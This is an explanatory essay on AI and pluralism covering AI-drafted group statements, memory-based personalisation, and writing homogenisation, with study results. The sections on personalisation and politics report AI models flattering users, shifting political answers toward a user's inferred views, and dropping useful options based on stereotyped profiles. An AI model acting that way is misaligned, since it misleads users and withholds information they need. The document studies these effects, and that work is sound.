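For example, once the first seven groups of cycle-path supporters have left, the model can no longer find 100 people who want another statement about the path. Unlike a vote on residents' submitted statements, the procedure can also generate new ones that suit a group better than anything its members wrote.

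Researchers tried this method on abortion policy, using 100 US residents' written views to produce five statements. They then matched the statements to equal-sized groups in a new sample of 100 people. In the new sample, 84 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one gave a rating below "well". This is impressive for such a divisive subject, although it is one small trial on one issue.

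The proof assumes that the model predicts everyone's ratings correctly and always finds the best statement. In tests on the abortion data, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 on a seven-point scale. A sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), proves a weaker guarantee for imperfect models. If predicted ratings are off by at most β and the statements fall short of the best possible by at most δ, a group's representation may fall short by up to 2β + δ. The guarantee therefore weakens gradually as errors grow, and it is weakest for people whose opinions the model predicts poorly.

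It also leaves the council to choose the number of statements, which can determine whether a small group is represented. With ten statements, the 100 wildlife supporters are owed one. With five, the threshold rises to 200 people and they are owed none. Even with ten, they are owed none if they split evenly over whether to allow walkers on the line, since neither half has 100 members. And if the seven statements about the cycle path are nearly identical, three statements marked with their numbers of supporters (700, 200 and 100) would give the same information in less space. A longer list makes sense when the extra statements give different reasons for the same position.

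### When a group wants one statement

Sometimes a group needs a single text that all its members can sign. The best-known system for this is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it searches for agreement in small groups.

Each participant first writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then drafts group statements, perhaps 32 of them. A second model predicts how each participant would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick the winners of this simulated election. Participants rank the leading statements themselves and write criticisms of the one that wins. The system uses the criticisms to draft new statements and holds another simulated election. Finally,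 participants choose between the original winner and the revised one. The developers tested the system with different parts removed and found that the simulated election contributed more than any other part.

In the trials, participants gave these statements more support than statements by human mediators. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), just over 56 per cent preferred the machine's version. The machine produced its statements in seconds, while human mediators took minutes. A round of criticism increased support for the statements, and groups were less divided afterwards. The results also held in a representative sample of the UK population.

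How well the process serves minorities depends on the majority's preferences as well as the voting rule. The developers used the Schulze method, which selects the statement that beats every other head-to-head, if one exists. If the 700 cycle-path supporters all rank a purely pro-path statement first, it beats every rival by 700 to 300 and wins. The other residents can influence the result only if enough of the majority prefers wording that accommodates them. Something like this seems to have happened in the trials, where the first statements gave majority and minority opinions weight in proportion to their numbers and the revised ones gave minorities somewhat more.

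Those trials involved groups of up to five people. Tessler and colleagues warn that the same process with a large group might yield "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the statements in stages. This would make each step easier to check, but it creates a new risk for minorities. If the 100 wildlife supporters are spread evenly, each sits with nine people who want something else. Their position could disappear in the first round, even though one resident in ten holds it, unless every table records dissent.

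Critics object to the search for agreement itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas did not think discussion should be steered towards consensus. On this view, people deliberate to give and test reasons, and a system that looks for the most acceptable wording may bypass that. Palomo Hernández adds that choosing what to optimise already assumes a view of what deliberation is for. He and Oleart also argue that such technical fixes can take the politics out of political disputes.

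Such a statement can hide disagreement. In the railway case, nearly all 1,000 residents might endorse "The line should benefit the whole community and respect its natural surroundings." But the council would not learn whether to lay tarmac or track, and might believe that the dispute was over. Participants in the trials also never spoke to each other, so they may have accepted a text without understanding why others disagreed with it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the system does not inform participants about the issue either.

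Supporters can reply that the process includes criticism and that people can reject the result. That is a fair defence when a group has to produce a joint text, such as a letter or house rules, but it does not make the text a good description of what the group thinks. To describe a group's views, *Habermolt* (2026) points to Pol.is, a platform where participants vote on each other's statements and software maps the groups that emerge. A council could use both, publishing the joint statement with a list of remaining disagreements.

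### Checking for what a summary loses or adds

Omission is the easiest failure to test for when the opinions are available. The council can ask people from each group whether the report represents them, then check the lowest group score as well as the average. It can also delete all 100 replies from wildlife supporters and generate the report again several times. If the new reports look just like the old ones, those replies had no influence.

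A report can mention every position and still mislead. "Some residents want a cycle path, while others want to protect wildlife" suggests an even split, when 700 residents want the path and 100 want to protect wildlife. To detect this false balance, the council can swap the number of supporters on each side and check whether the report changes accordingly. The simplest fix is to state the numbers in the text. Where residents disagree about a fact, such as whether bats live in the tunnel, the report still needs to label the evidence separately from the numbers.

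Catching invented positions requires the opposite check, from the report back to the replies. Every position in the report should link to specific replies, and a person should read a sample of them. Models need this supervision even in simpler tasks. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that they overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints in a text and misread concessions. A model could count a resident who writes "A path would be lovely, but not if it drives out the bats" as a supporter of the path.

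Intensity is harder to preserve. Many of the 700 might be almost as happy with trains, while most of the wildlife supporters might regard any building on the line as a serious loss. "Most residents prefer a cycle path" would be true but would leave out this difference, which the council needs to know about. Residents could say how much the outcome matters to them and which alternatives they could accept. But Tessler and colleagues caution that strength of feeling may not be comparable between people, and that people may exaggerate if it gains them influence. The council should therefore report intensity next to the number of supporters rather than multiply the two into a single score. It can also show each group the sentence about its position and ask whether it is too weak, too strong or about right.

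## Personalising with memory and user profiles

An answer that sets out every view takes effort to read, and much of it may not apply to the reader. An assistant that remembers its user can leave out whatever doesn't suit her. But she sees only the tailored answer, so she may never learn what was left out.

### How a remark becomes part of a later answer

Suppose a woman looking for care for her mother tells an assistant in March, "I visited two care homes today and hated both." In October she asks where her uncle could recover from a hip operation. The assistant suggests help from relatives and visits from paid carers, but not a few weeks in a nursing home.

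Three steps connect the remark to the answer. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MemBubble*, write them as:

M = W(H)
r = R(M, q)
y ~ π(· | q, r)

The writing step W turns the history of past conversations, H, into a store of memories, M. One memory might be "User dislikes care homes", which leaves out that she had seen only two. The retrieval step R then picks out the memories r that seem relevant to a new question q, often by comparing embeddings. A question about recovering from an operation resembles the note about care homes, so the system adds the note to the question. The model π then samples its answer y based on the combined text.

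In this case, the writing step recorded one bad afternoon as a general preference, the retrieval step applied that preference to a different relative with a different need, and the model treated a dislike as a ban.

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tracked what ChatGPT saved to memory, using new accounts for two invented users with opposing American political views. At first they only repeated each user's opinions, up to ten times, and ChatGPT saved nothing. When they discussed abortion with it instead, it saved a note after eight messages. It then saved "I support DEI programs" (diversity, equity and inclusion) the first time they wrote it. In a conversation in favour of vaccination, the first note it saved was about where to share health information, not the user's support for vaccination.

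They then asked eight questions on other subjects. The user with Republican views got more answers that mentioned "economy" and "local", and the user with Democratic views got more that mentioned "democracy" and "global". The study covers a few answers from one older model, GPT-4o, so some of these differences may be due to chance. It still shows how hard it is for a user to predict what a system will save.

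### What to tailor

A stored remark can affect an answer's style, the practical constraints it takes into account, the options it mentions or the viewpoints it presents. Tailoring style, for instance by keeping replies short, rarely deprives the user of information. Constraints are facts that limit what she can do, such as her budget or the distance to her mother's house, and an assistant that ignores them wastes her time.

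The risk of narrowing comes mainly from tailoring options and viewpoints. An assistant tailors options when it drops a possibility because the user seems to dislike it. It tailors viewpoints when it changes the reasons or values in an answer, for example by stressing family duty to someone who once mentioned her church.

A memory system can easily confuse a constraint with a preference. It might store both "We can't afford a care home" and "I hated both care homes we visited" as "no care homes". The first rules out care homes until the family's finances change, while a better care home might change the second speaker's mind. A system that saves the reason along with the conclusion can better judge when to raise the option again.

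### Fine-tuning a model for one person

Most products personalise by adding text about the user to the prompt. A developer can instead train the model on each person's past choices. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches by testing them on the people who had made those choices. For the original PRISM dataset, 1,500 people from 75 countries had described how they wanted AI to behave and rated replies from 21 models. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to talk to four models without knowing which was which.

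The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B as Meta released it. A second model was the same Llama fine-tuned on everyone's pooled PRISM choices, and a third also learned from each person's own choices. The fourth was a Llama model whose prompt described the user, either by demographic details alone or with a summary of the person's preferences written by GPT-4o.

Individual fine-tuning gives each person an embedding, a short set of numbers that the software places in front of the question as if it were ten extra tokens. PRISM contains only about 46 ratings per person, too few to learn each embedding from scratch, so the method builds them all from shared components:

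eᵢ = Σ wᵢₖ Vₖ

Here eᵢ is person i's embedding, Vₖ is a component that all users share, and wᵢₖ is the weight that person i gives it. If one component happened to produce blunt answers and another comforting ones, a person who kept choosing blunt answers would end up with a larger weight on the first. (Real components need not have such clear meanings.) Training uses direct preference optimisation with a loss in two parts:

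Loss = α · (loss with the person's embedding) + (1 − α) · (loss with a generic embedding)

The second part teaches the model what people in general prefer, and the generic embedding serves new users.

| Model | Chosen as best first reply | Rating after the conversation, against the generic model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Individually fine-tuned | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Fine-tuned on pooled choices | 28.5% | +4.3 |
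| Generic | 22.0% | 0 |
| Prompted with user details | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Individual fine-tuning gained only 1.5 points over pooled training, and after full conversations people did not rank the individually tuned models first significantly more often. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on a diverse group's choices. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people share many preferences about how an assistant should reply. They add that the pooled model may learn what people who ask a certain kind of question tend to like, which already tailors its answers a little. Pooling may still override minorities, because an average over 530 people can hide large gains for a few with unusual values.

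The poor result for prompting is weak evidence about products such as ChatGPT, because Kirk and colleagues used small open models and simple prompts. They expect prompting to work better with leading models. The prompted models wrote the shortest first replies, averaging 262 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 355 for the fine-tuned ones. Every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that people chose a reply by 1.57. After adjusting for length, the prompted models were no longer significantly less likely to be people's first choice.

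Fine-tuning had drawbacks. On scales from 1 to 10, an AI judge scored the fine-tuned models 0.50 points higher on sycophancy and 0.63 points higher on relationship-seeking, which means acting like a friend. People gave higher ratings when models showed either trait. With length and other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100. A company that trains on ratings from short conversations will therefore tend to make its assistant more flattering, whether or not it pools the ratings.

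The participants also rated how acceptable they found different ways of personalising. Active methods, in which people rate answers or state their preferences, averaged 74.2 out of 100. Passive methods, which infer preferences from chat history, demographics or psychological traits, averaged 52.5. People may be right to trust what they state themselves, since 92 per cent agreed that the description they wrote in 2023 still reflected their preferences. That figure does not measure the accuracy of notes that a system has inferred.

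### How memory narrows repeated answers

Kirk and colleagues measured which models people liked, not how many options the models offered. MemBubble, published by Tan and colleagues in October 2026, measured variety directly in 1,000 cases built from real conversations. Each case pairs a preference with a question in the same category but about a different situation. For example, someone may prefer to write AWS Lambda functions (small programs that run on Amazon's servers) in Python. The test question asks which programming language to use for another task, where Java or Go would also be reasonable.

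The researchers mixed the conversation that revealed the preference with up to 50 unrelated ones and ran the history through five memory systems. They sampled ten answers per question from each of six models. An AI judge put answers in the same group if a user who had seen one would gain little from seeing another, and the researchers then calculated the entropy of the groups.

| What the model received with the question | Change in entropy against no memory |
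|---|---|
| The full history | +2.4% |
| Memories from MemoryOS | −21.8% |
| Past sessions found by simple retrieval | −22.8% |
| Memories from MemoryBank | −39.6% |
| Memories from A-Mem | −39.9% |
| Memories from mem0 | −46.7% |

Across the five memory systems, entropy fell by 34.1 per cent on average. With these systems, all ten answers were equivalent in about 34 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent without memory. The full history changed entropy only slightly on average, but its effect differed between models. It lowered entropy from 1.37 to 1.03 bits for Claude Haiku 4.5 but raised it from 1.14 to 1.36 bits for GLM-5.3-flash.

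A few saved notes probably narrow answers more than the full history they came from because they make the user's preference more prominent. In the full history, the preference takes up one conversation among dozens. A memory system finds that conversation, often reduces it to a short statement, and puts it right beside the question. Two results fit this explanation. Answers matched the stored preference more often where variety fell most, and the loss of variety generally shrank as the researchers added unrelated conversations. With A-Mem, the models gave 1.39 fewer distinct answers out of ten when the history held only the conversation that revealed the preference, but 0.54 fewer when it also held 100 others. Tan and colleagues leave the cause to future research, so this explanation remains an inference.

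None of the simple remedies closed the gap:

- A system prompt that requested diverse responses had little effect.
- Rewording the question ten ways increased variety with and without memory, so the gap remained.
- Temperatures above 1 added little, and more reasoning tended to reduce variety slightly.
- Retrieving 20 memories instead of one helped some systems modestly and left mem0 about where it started.

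Tan and colleagues accept that users may want some of this tailoring. A person who likes Python for one job may well want it for the next. The questions also call for a single recommendation, so the loss matters most to someone who asks again or faces a series of similar decisions. The benchmark tracks one user at a time, so it does not measure the variety between users, which tailoring may increase.

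### Useful options that a profile removes

To find out whether tailoring costs people anything they need, researchers have to decide which options are useful to a given user. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, did this as part of PRISK, a set of tests for personalised models. They combined 50 user profiles with 100 requests for advice and pooled the models' answers to each request into a list of about 20 options. They then marked the options that would help each user and calculated:

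Useful-item recall = useful options in the answer / all useful options for that user

PRISK also measures sycophancy and irrelevant tailoring, such as mentioning someone's divorce in an answer to a maths problem. Wang and colleagues tested 13 models under four conditions: with no information about the user; with a profile covering ten attributes, such as age, job, health and mood; with memories retrieved from invented past conversations; and with both the profile and the memories. The table shows the average results across the models. Higher scores are better in every row.

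| Measure (0–100) | Neither | Profile | Memories | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of irrelevant tailoring | 100 | 51 | 95 | 54 |
| Useful options included | 81 | 43 | 55 | 40 |
| Resistance to sycophancy | 87 | 31 | 67 | 25 |

The profile caused most of the harm. With both sources of information, the models left out about 60 per cent of the options that would have helped the user, compared with 19 per cent with neither. The options they left out depended partly on the user's gender, age and physical health, so some of the omissions follow stereotypes. Models differed most on irrelevant tailoring, where GPT-5.4-mini scored 97 with a profile and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11.

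Wang and colleagues then had the model first consider whether it needed the user's information. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant tailoring rose from 16 to 91, but its share of useful options rose only from 31 to 39. A model can apparently stop mentioning someone's job without restoring the options it dropped because of that job.

These are stress tests in which the invented conversations deliberately resemble the question without helping to answer it, and few products would supply all ten attributes every time. Human annotators agreed with about 84 per cent of the judgements about which options were useful. Five well-explained options may also serve someone better than a list of fifteen. Wang and colleagues note that some behaviour they count as a risk, such as adapting to a user's mood, may be welcome in a companion app. Even so, a drop from 81 to 40 is too large to attribute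 to tidier answers without checking what was left out.

### Answers that follow a user's politics

Political views are a hard case because a user may never state them and may not notice when an answer changes to match them. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put survey questions to six models and varied only how the asker described themselves. By default, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 per cent of 500 questions that divide American parties. That share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85 and 93 per cent when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. Measured by the distance between models' and voters' answers, the shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left.

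The default answers may already be tailored. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer an anonymous asker wanted to hear, the models picked the answer Democrats prefer in 75 per cent of cases. Models cannot reliably report what drives their answers, but the result is a reason not to assume that answers given without a profile are neutral. The size of the rightward shift should also be treated with some caution, because the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", which a model could interpret as a request to answer like one.

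In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), scripted users held 7,500 conversations with six systems. They revealed their views through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT-5.5 usually took a position and shifted it towards the user's. Google's Gemma 4 declined to take a position with any user. Claude Opus 4.8 took one 35 per cent of the time with strongly conservative users and almost never with anyone else, but it did not adopt the conservatives' view. Grok 4.3 shifted towards conservative users' views but gave liberal users centrist answers. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems gave every user the same answer.

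An average score would miss most of this, because a system that gives liberals and conservatives opposite answers can have the same average as one that gives everyone a balanced answer. Timoneda found that, between two versions of Grok, the average position stayed about the same while the treatment of liberal users changed.

Real chat histories also affect how readily models agree with users. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of conversations from 38 students, then asked models for advice on personal conflicts in which the user might be at fault. Adding a memory profile of the student increased overly agreeable advice by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1. The models' political explanations moved towards a student's views only when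 the model had inferred them correctly.

In a debate, the model may shift its position more than the person does. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) assigned 266 people to read a statement or argue with a chatbot about a controversial topic. People's opinions hardly changed, but the chatbot's position moved towards theirs, and it moved further when the chatbot had personal details about them. Someone who uses such a chatbot to hear opposing views will therefore hear less of them as the debate continues.

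### What a five-day trial measured

Most of these experiments look at single answers or short conversations. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer experiment by Google DeepMind, in which 992 people talked to an assistant about their relationships over five days. Each person's assistant either remembered earlier sessions, had a summary of a survey the person had filled in, or knew nothing about them.

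People felt closer to the assistant as the days went by, but personalisation did not add to this closeness or make them accept more impossible suggestions. The amount of personal information in people's messages grew faster in the memory group than in the group without personalisation. By the end, people who had used the survey-based assistant were more comfortable asking human experts for advice than people who had used the non-personalised one.

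Akbulut and colleagues did not measure how many options the assistants offered or which views they left out, so their reassuring results on closeness and reliance do not conflict with MemBubble or PRISK. They also told the assistants to use only what people had disclosed, so the trial did not test the inferences that cause much of the political tailoring.

### Testing a product with a swapped profile

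Before releasing a memory feature, a developer can ask the model the same question with no profile, with a real user's profile and with a profile that has the opposite preference. Comparing the first two answers shows what the user loses through personalisation. The answer for the opposite profile helps show whether the preference caused that loss, without treating the default answer as neutral. Wang and colleagues ran part of this test when they reversed the preferences in users' profiles, and 94.8 per cent of the responses they checked switched sides.

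The practical constraints must stay the same in both profiles. Suppose the woman looking for care has a modest budget and lives an hour from her mother. Her real profile includes a preference for care within the family, which the opposed profile replaces with a preference for professional care. Reviewers who know her constraints but not her preference agree on eight useful options. The developer samples 20 answers in each condition and counts an option as present if it appears in at least half of them.

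| Useful option | No profile | Real profile (family care) | Opposed profile (professional care) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care home | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sheltered housing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Live-in carer | No | No | Yes |
| Paid visits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Day centre | No | Yes | No |
| Flat near the family | Yes | Yes | No |
| Moving in with her daughter | Yes | Yes | No |
| Siblings sharing the care | Yes | Yes | No |
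| Recall | 6/8 = 75% | 5/8 = 63% | 4/8 = 50% |

With the real profile, recall falls by only one option because the list loses two, the care home and sheltered housing, and gains the day centre. Both lost options return under the opposed profile, which suggests that the user's preference caused the loss. Two women with the same budget and travel distance but opposed preferences would get lists that share only paid visits. A developer who looked only at recall would miss most of this, so the test should compare the lists as well as the scores.

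The options that appear also vary by chance, so the developer should run the condition without a profile twice. If those two batches differ by two options, losing two options when the profile is added is weak evidence that the profile removed them, and the test needs more samples or more questions.

Some questions should serve as controls. For example, the safe dose of a medicine should be the same under both preferences. But the options should change if the developer changes a constraint, such as by adding that the mother uses a wheelchair, because a memory feature that never alters an answer is useless.

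Real people should judge which options are useful. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate their participants, it ranked the four models in roughly the right order overall. But it identified an individual's favourite in only 32 to 40 per cent of trials, compared with 25 per cent by chance. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69 per cent of the time.

### Choosing a memory design

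The test can also compare ways of designing the memory. Researchers have tried some of them, though seldom with lost options as the measure.

| Design | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Group memories by area of life | Tested: less unrelated material in answers, almost no effect on sycophancy |
| Retrieve only very similar memories | Tested: much less unrelated material, but most useful memories lost too |
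| Have the model check relevance first | Tested: large effect on irrelevant tailoring, small effect on lost options |
| Show users their stored preferences | People favour active methods, but the effect on options is untested |
| Offer an untailored view | Tested as a comparison condition, not as a feature |
| Add an alternative outside the profile | Untested, though a general request for diversity did little |

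The evidence on scoped memory, which limits where the model applies a stored fact, comes from Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*. They gave seven models memories sorted under headings such as health, work and finance, instead of one long list, and let the sorting model add new headings. The share of answers into which unrelated memories leaked fell by an average of 8.8 percentage points, from 56.2 per cent. The rate at which the models failed to use a helpful memory also fell slightly, from 23.3 to 20.7 per cent. A strict similarity threshold cut leakage to 24.4 per cent, but the models then failed to use helpful memories 71.3 per cent of the time.

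Sorting memories by category barely changed sycophancy, which stayed around 95 per cent on a test designed to provoke it. It probably wouldn't prevent the narrowing in MemBubble either, because there the preference and the question belong to the same category. An assistant can use categories to keep a user's diabetes out of her tax advice, but not to decide whether her dislike of two care homes should count when her uncle needs a nursing home.

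For that, the user has to see when the preference affects an answer. A settings page that lists saved memories helps only people who visit it, and does not show which memory shaped which answer. The assistant could instead mention the preference in its reply, as with assumptions about culture: "I've left out nursing homes because you disliked two care homes in March. Should I include them?" The woman could then correct the note, limit it to her mother or confirm it.

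Showing her an untailored answer as well would let her compare the two, and PRISK suggests that she would often find useful options in it. The untailored answer should still fit her constraints, or it will fill up with homes she cannot afford. It would also reflect the model's defaults, including any political lean.

Adding one alternative from outside the profile is easier for the user, who doesn't have to open a second answer. In October the assistant would suggest relatives and paid visits first, then add that a short nursing-home stay with daily physiotherapy may suit her uncle, even though she disliked the homes she saw for her mother. The alternative has to come from options that reviewers or other users found useful, because a random one would raise a diversity score without helping her. Developers would also need to check whether people read these suggestions or learn to skip them.

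## Helping people write without making their work alike

An assistant's suggestions spread further when people put them into their own writing. Suppose a hundred people ask for help with a eulogy for a parent, and the assistant advises them all to open with one of the parent's small habits. The advice improves most of the eulogies. An undertaker who heard all hundred would notice that they now begin the same way, but each mourner hears only one.

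Doshi and Hauser showed this pattern in 2024 with 293 short stories. Some writers could request one plot idea from GPT-4, others up to five, and the rest had no AI. Raters found the stories with AI ideas more creative, but those stories were also more alike. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) report that the stories' similarity to their group's average story, on a scale up to 100, was 89.96 without AI, 90.83 with one idea and 90.68 with up to five. The differences look small partly because short stories of this kind all score high.

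A year earlier, Padmakumar and He compared argumentative essays that people wrote alone or with one of two language models. According to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026), co-writing with InstructGPT, a model tuned on human feedback, made different authors' essays in that study more similar and less varied in vocabulary and content.

### Borrowed ideas and polished wording

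An AI tool can supply a writer's idea or only help express it. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) compared these two uses in a study of 644 writers, about half of them native English speakers. Each wrote four metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class, and briefly explained each one. One group worked alone. The second saw five metaphors from GPT-4o before writing their own. The third wrote their own metaphors and then saw five AI explanations of each. The table shows the average similarity between a metaphor and the others its group wrote on the same topic.

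| Writers | No AI | AI ideas | Own idea, AI explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

AI ideas made the metaphors clearly more alike, while AI explanations had no significant effect. Dong and Yakura conclude that people should produce the ideas and let AI refine them. But the writers who got AI explanations had finished their metaphors before they saw any AI text, so it could have had little effect on them. It did make their wording more uniform. When the researchers compared metaphors and explanations together, this group's work was more alike than the unassisted group's, and the difference was at least as large as for people who got AI ideas.

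Without AI, non-native speakers wrote more varied metaphors than native speakers. With AI ideas, the gap narrowed from 0.024 to 0.006, though this change could be due to chance.

Individual writers still had a reason to use AI ideas. When 351 other people rated the metaphors out of 100, AI ideas raised native speakers' scores for novelty and surprise by 4.8 points. The gain was about 7.5 points near the bottom of the range and 4.5 near the top.

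The largest study of style is Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. The researchers measured how much the complexity of writing varied between texts in 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 computer science papers. Variation fell in all three after ChatGPT's release. It had already been falling among the papers, but the decline steepened. For stories and papers, but not for news, the amount of AI-written text also helped predict later changes in variation. Trends like these cannot rule out other causes, so the researchers also ran an experiment.

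Researchers had three models polish 1,000 stories and 1,000 papers from before ChatGPT, then compared the results with the originals. Most rewrites kept the meaning but reduced the variance in complexity, typically by a fifth to a half. In one exception, the variance rose by 23 per cent when Llama 3 corrected the papers' grammar.

Polishing also hid clues about the author, which writers who want privacy may welcome. Programs that guess a writer's traits from text lost an average of 6 points out of 100 on a standard accuracy score. For age group, the score fell from 35 to 26, barely above the 24 expected from guessing, and the programs too often labeled authors as older or as Democrats. The programs had learned only from original texts, so they may have missed clues that survived in another form. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press summary, notes that some links weakened,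 such as the one between loyalty and words about friends, while others held, such as the one between neuroticism and negative-emotion words.

Inoshita and colleagues studied the structure of arguments by having GPT-5-mini rewrite 1,375 student essays, on car-free cities or the US electoral college, under three different prompts. GPT-5 then scored all the essays. Average quality rose from 2.7 to between 4.2 and 4.7 out of 6, while the variance in cohesion, meaning how well an essay's parts connect, fell by 68 to 78 per cent. Under the simplest prompt ("Please improve the following essay"), cohesion became more uniform mainly because the weaker essays improved, which few teachers would regret. The least cohesive third rose from 2.09 to 4.07 out of 5, and the most cohesive third from 3.49 to 4.12.

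The simplest prompt cut the variance in depth of argument by 47 per cent, while one that asked for stronger structure and counterarguments raised it by 89 per cent. After rewriting, the essays also differed more in how many viewpoints they included. But these scores do not show which viewpoints they were, so a hundred essays could gain the same counterargument and still look more diverse. No students used the tool, and OpenAI models did both the rewriting and the marking, so the study shows what automatic rewriting does to essays, not how students think.

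### Western suggestions for Indian writers

When a shared writing tool follows one culture's habits, writers from other cultures have to change more to match it. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested this with 60 Indians and 58 Americans in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. Everyone wrote in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and then drafted an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Participants were randomly assigned to write either alone or with short autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o.

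The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 when both groups had it. To find the direction of the change, the researchers compared each group's AI-assisted texts with the other group's unassisted texts. AI made Indian texts more similar to unassisted American texts by 0.22 standard deviations, and American texts more similar to unassisted Indian texts by 0.12. A program that guessed each writer's country was right for 90.6 per cent of texts written without AI and 83.5 per cent of those written with it. On the emails, which didn't mention dishes or festivals that could reveal the writer's country, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent.

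The tool's suggestions show how this happens. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Most Indian writers kept typing until the tool suggested what they had in mind, but their descriptions still changed. One person writing about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while another using AI wrote about family gatherings and "happiness and warmth". Grammar correction does not explain the convergence, since AI reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries.

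The similarity results look more certain than they are because the tests treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although each text appears in many pairs. Wan and Kalman point out this problem in their own data. The share of Indians who chose an Indian public figure fell from 54 to 44 per cent, but with 24 people in one group and 36 in the other, that could easily be due to chance. The evidence for a shift in style is stronger because several different tests show it.

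### A mathematical model of shared style

Experiments last an hour or two, but people may use the same assistant for years. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, July 2026) models what could happen over many rounds of use. The model covers style, such as word choice and sentence construction, but not ideas.

Suppose Ana prefers to make requests directly ("Send me the file") 90 per cent of the time, and Ben prefers to do so 20 per cent of the time. The assistant they share does it 60 per cent of the time. After each use, a writer's style changes as follows:

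new style = (1 − α) · old style + α · [(1 − λ) · r + λ · q]

Here r is the writer's preferred style, q is the assistant's style, and α sets how fast the writer adapts. Conformity, λ, is the weight the writer gives to the assistant's style. Over time each writer settles at (1 − λ) · r + λ · q, whatever the value of α. If λ is 0.6, Ana ends at 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 60, or 72 per cent, and Ben at 44 per cent. The gap between them shrinks from 70 points to 28, or 40 per cent of its original size, because the assistant adds the same 36 points to both and each person's preference counts for only 0.4 of the result.

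| Assistant | Ana | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 20% | 70 |
| Shared and fixed | 72% | 44% | 28 |
| Shared, retrained on both writers' text | 69% | 41% | 28 |
| Personalised, half of each update from the user's own text | 75% | 35% | 40 |
| Fully personalised | 90% | 20% | 70 |

If the company keeps retraining the assistant on its users' text, the assistant's style drifts to the average of their preferences, here 55 per cent. The gap between the two writers stays at 28 percentage points, because the assistant still pulls both toward a single style. That style also depends on who writes the most. If 90 per cent of the training text came from people like Ana, it would settle at 83 per cent, and Ben would end up making direct requests 58 per cent of the time.

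A personalised assistant learns partly from its own user, so by conforming to it Ana conforms partly to herself. If ρ is the share of each update that comes from the user's own text, the remaining fraction of the gap is

(1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ)

With λ at 0.6 and ρ at 0.5, this is 0.4/0.7, or 57 per cent. An assistant that keeps Ana's style distinct may still narrow the options it offers her, as tests of memory have shown.

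Thejaswi and colleagues proved these results for writers who all conform to the same degree. They also simulated 100 writers with differing conformity. After 200 rounds, a measure of variety between writers was 0.057 when the updates used no personal feedback and 0.171 when all the feedback was personal. In their main simulation, retraining a shared assistant left less variety than keeping it fixed, so the equal gaps in the table depend on equal conformity. The value of 0.6 for λ is only an illustration, because nobody has yet estimated λ from real writers.

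### Why people may conform too much

In the second half of the paper, writers choose how far to conform to a fixed shared assistant. They weigh three things: the benefit of writing in the standard, easily readable way (b), the cost of departing from their own style (c), and the value of standing out from other writers (θ). If everyone has the same values, each writer's best choice is

λ = (b − θ) / (b − θ + c)

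while the best choice for the group is

λ = (b − 2θ) / (b − 2θ + c)

(If the top line is negative, the best choice is zero.) A difference between two writers benefits both, so the value of standing out counts twice for the group. When Ana removes an unusual turn of phrase, Ben's writing also stands out less, but she has no reason to consider that.

With b = 4, c = 2 and θ = 1, writers choose 0.6 when 0.5 would be best for the group. With b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 1.5, they again choose 0.6, but now the group would be best off if nobody conformed. A company therefore can't tell from its users' behaviour whether convergence is doing harm unless it also knows how much they value being distinct. Novelists competing for readers probably care a great deal, while mourners may not care whether a stranger's eulogy resembles theirs, in which case θ is zero and conformity doesn't harm the group.

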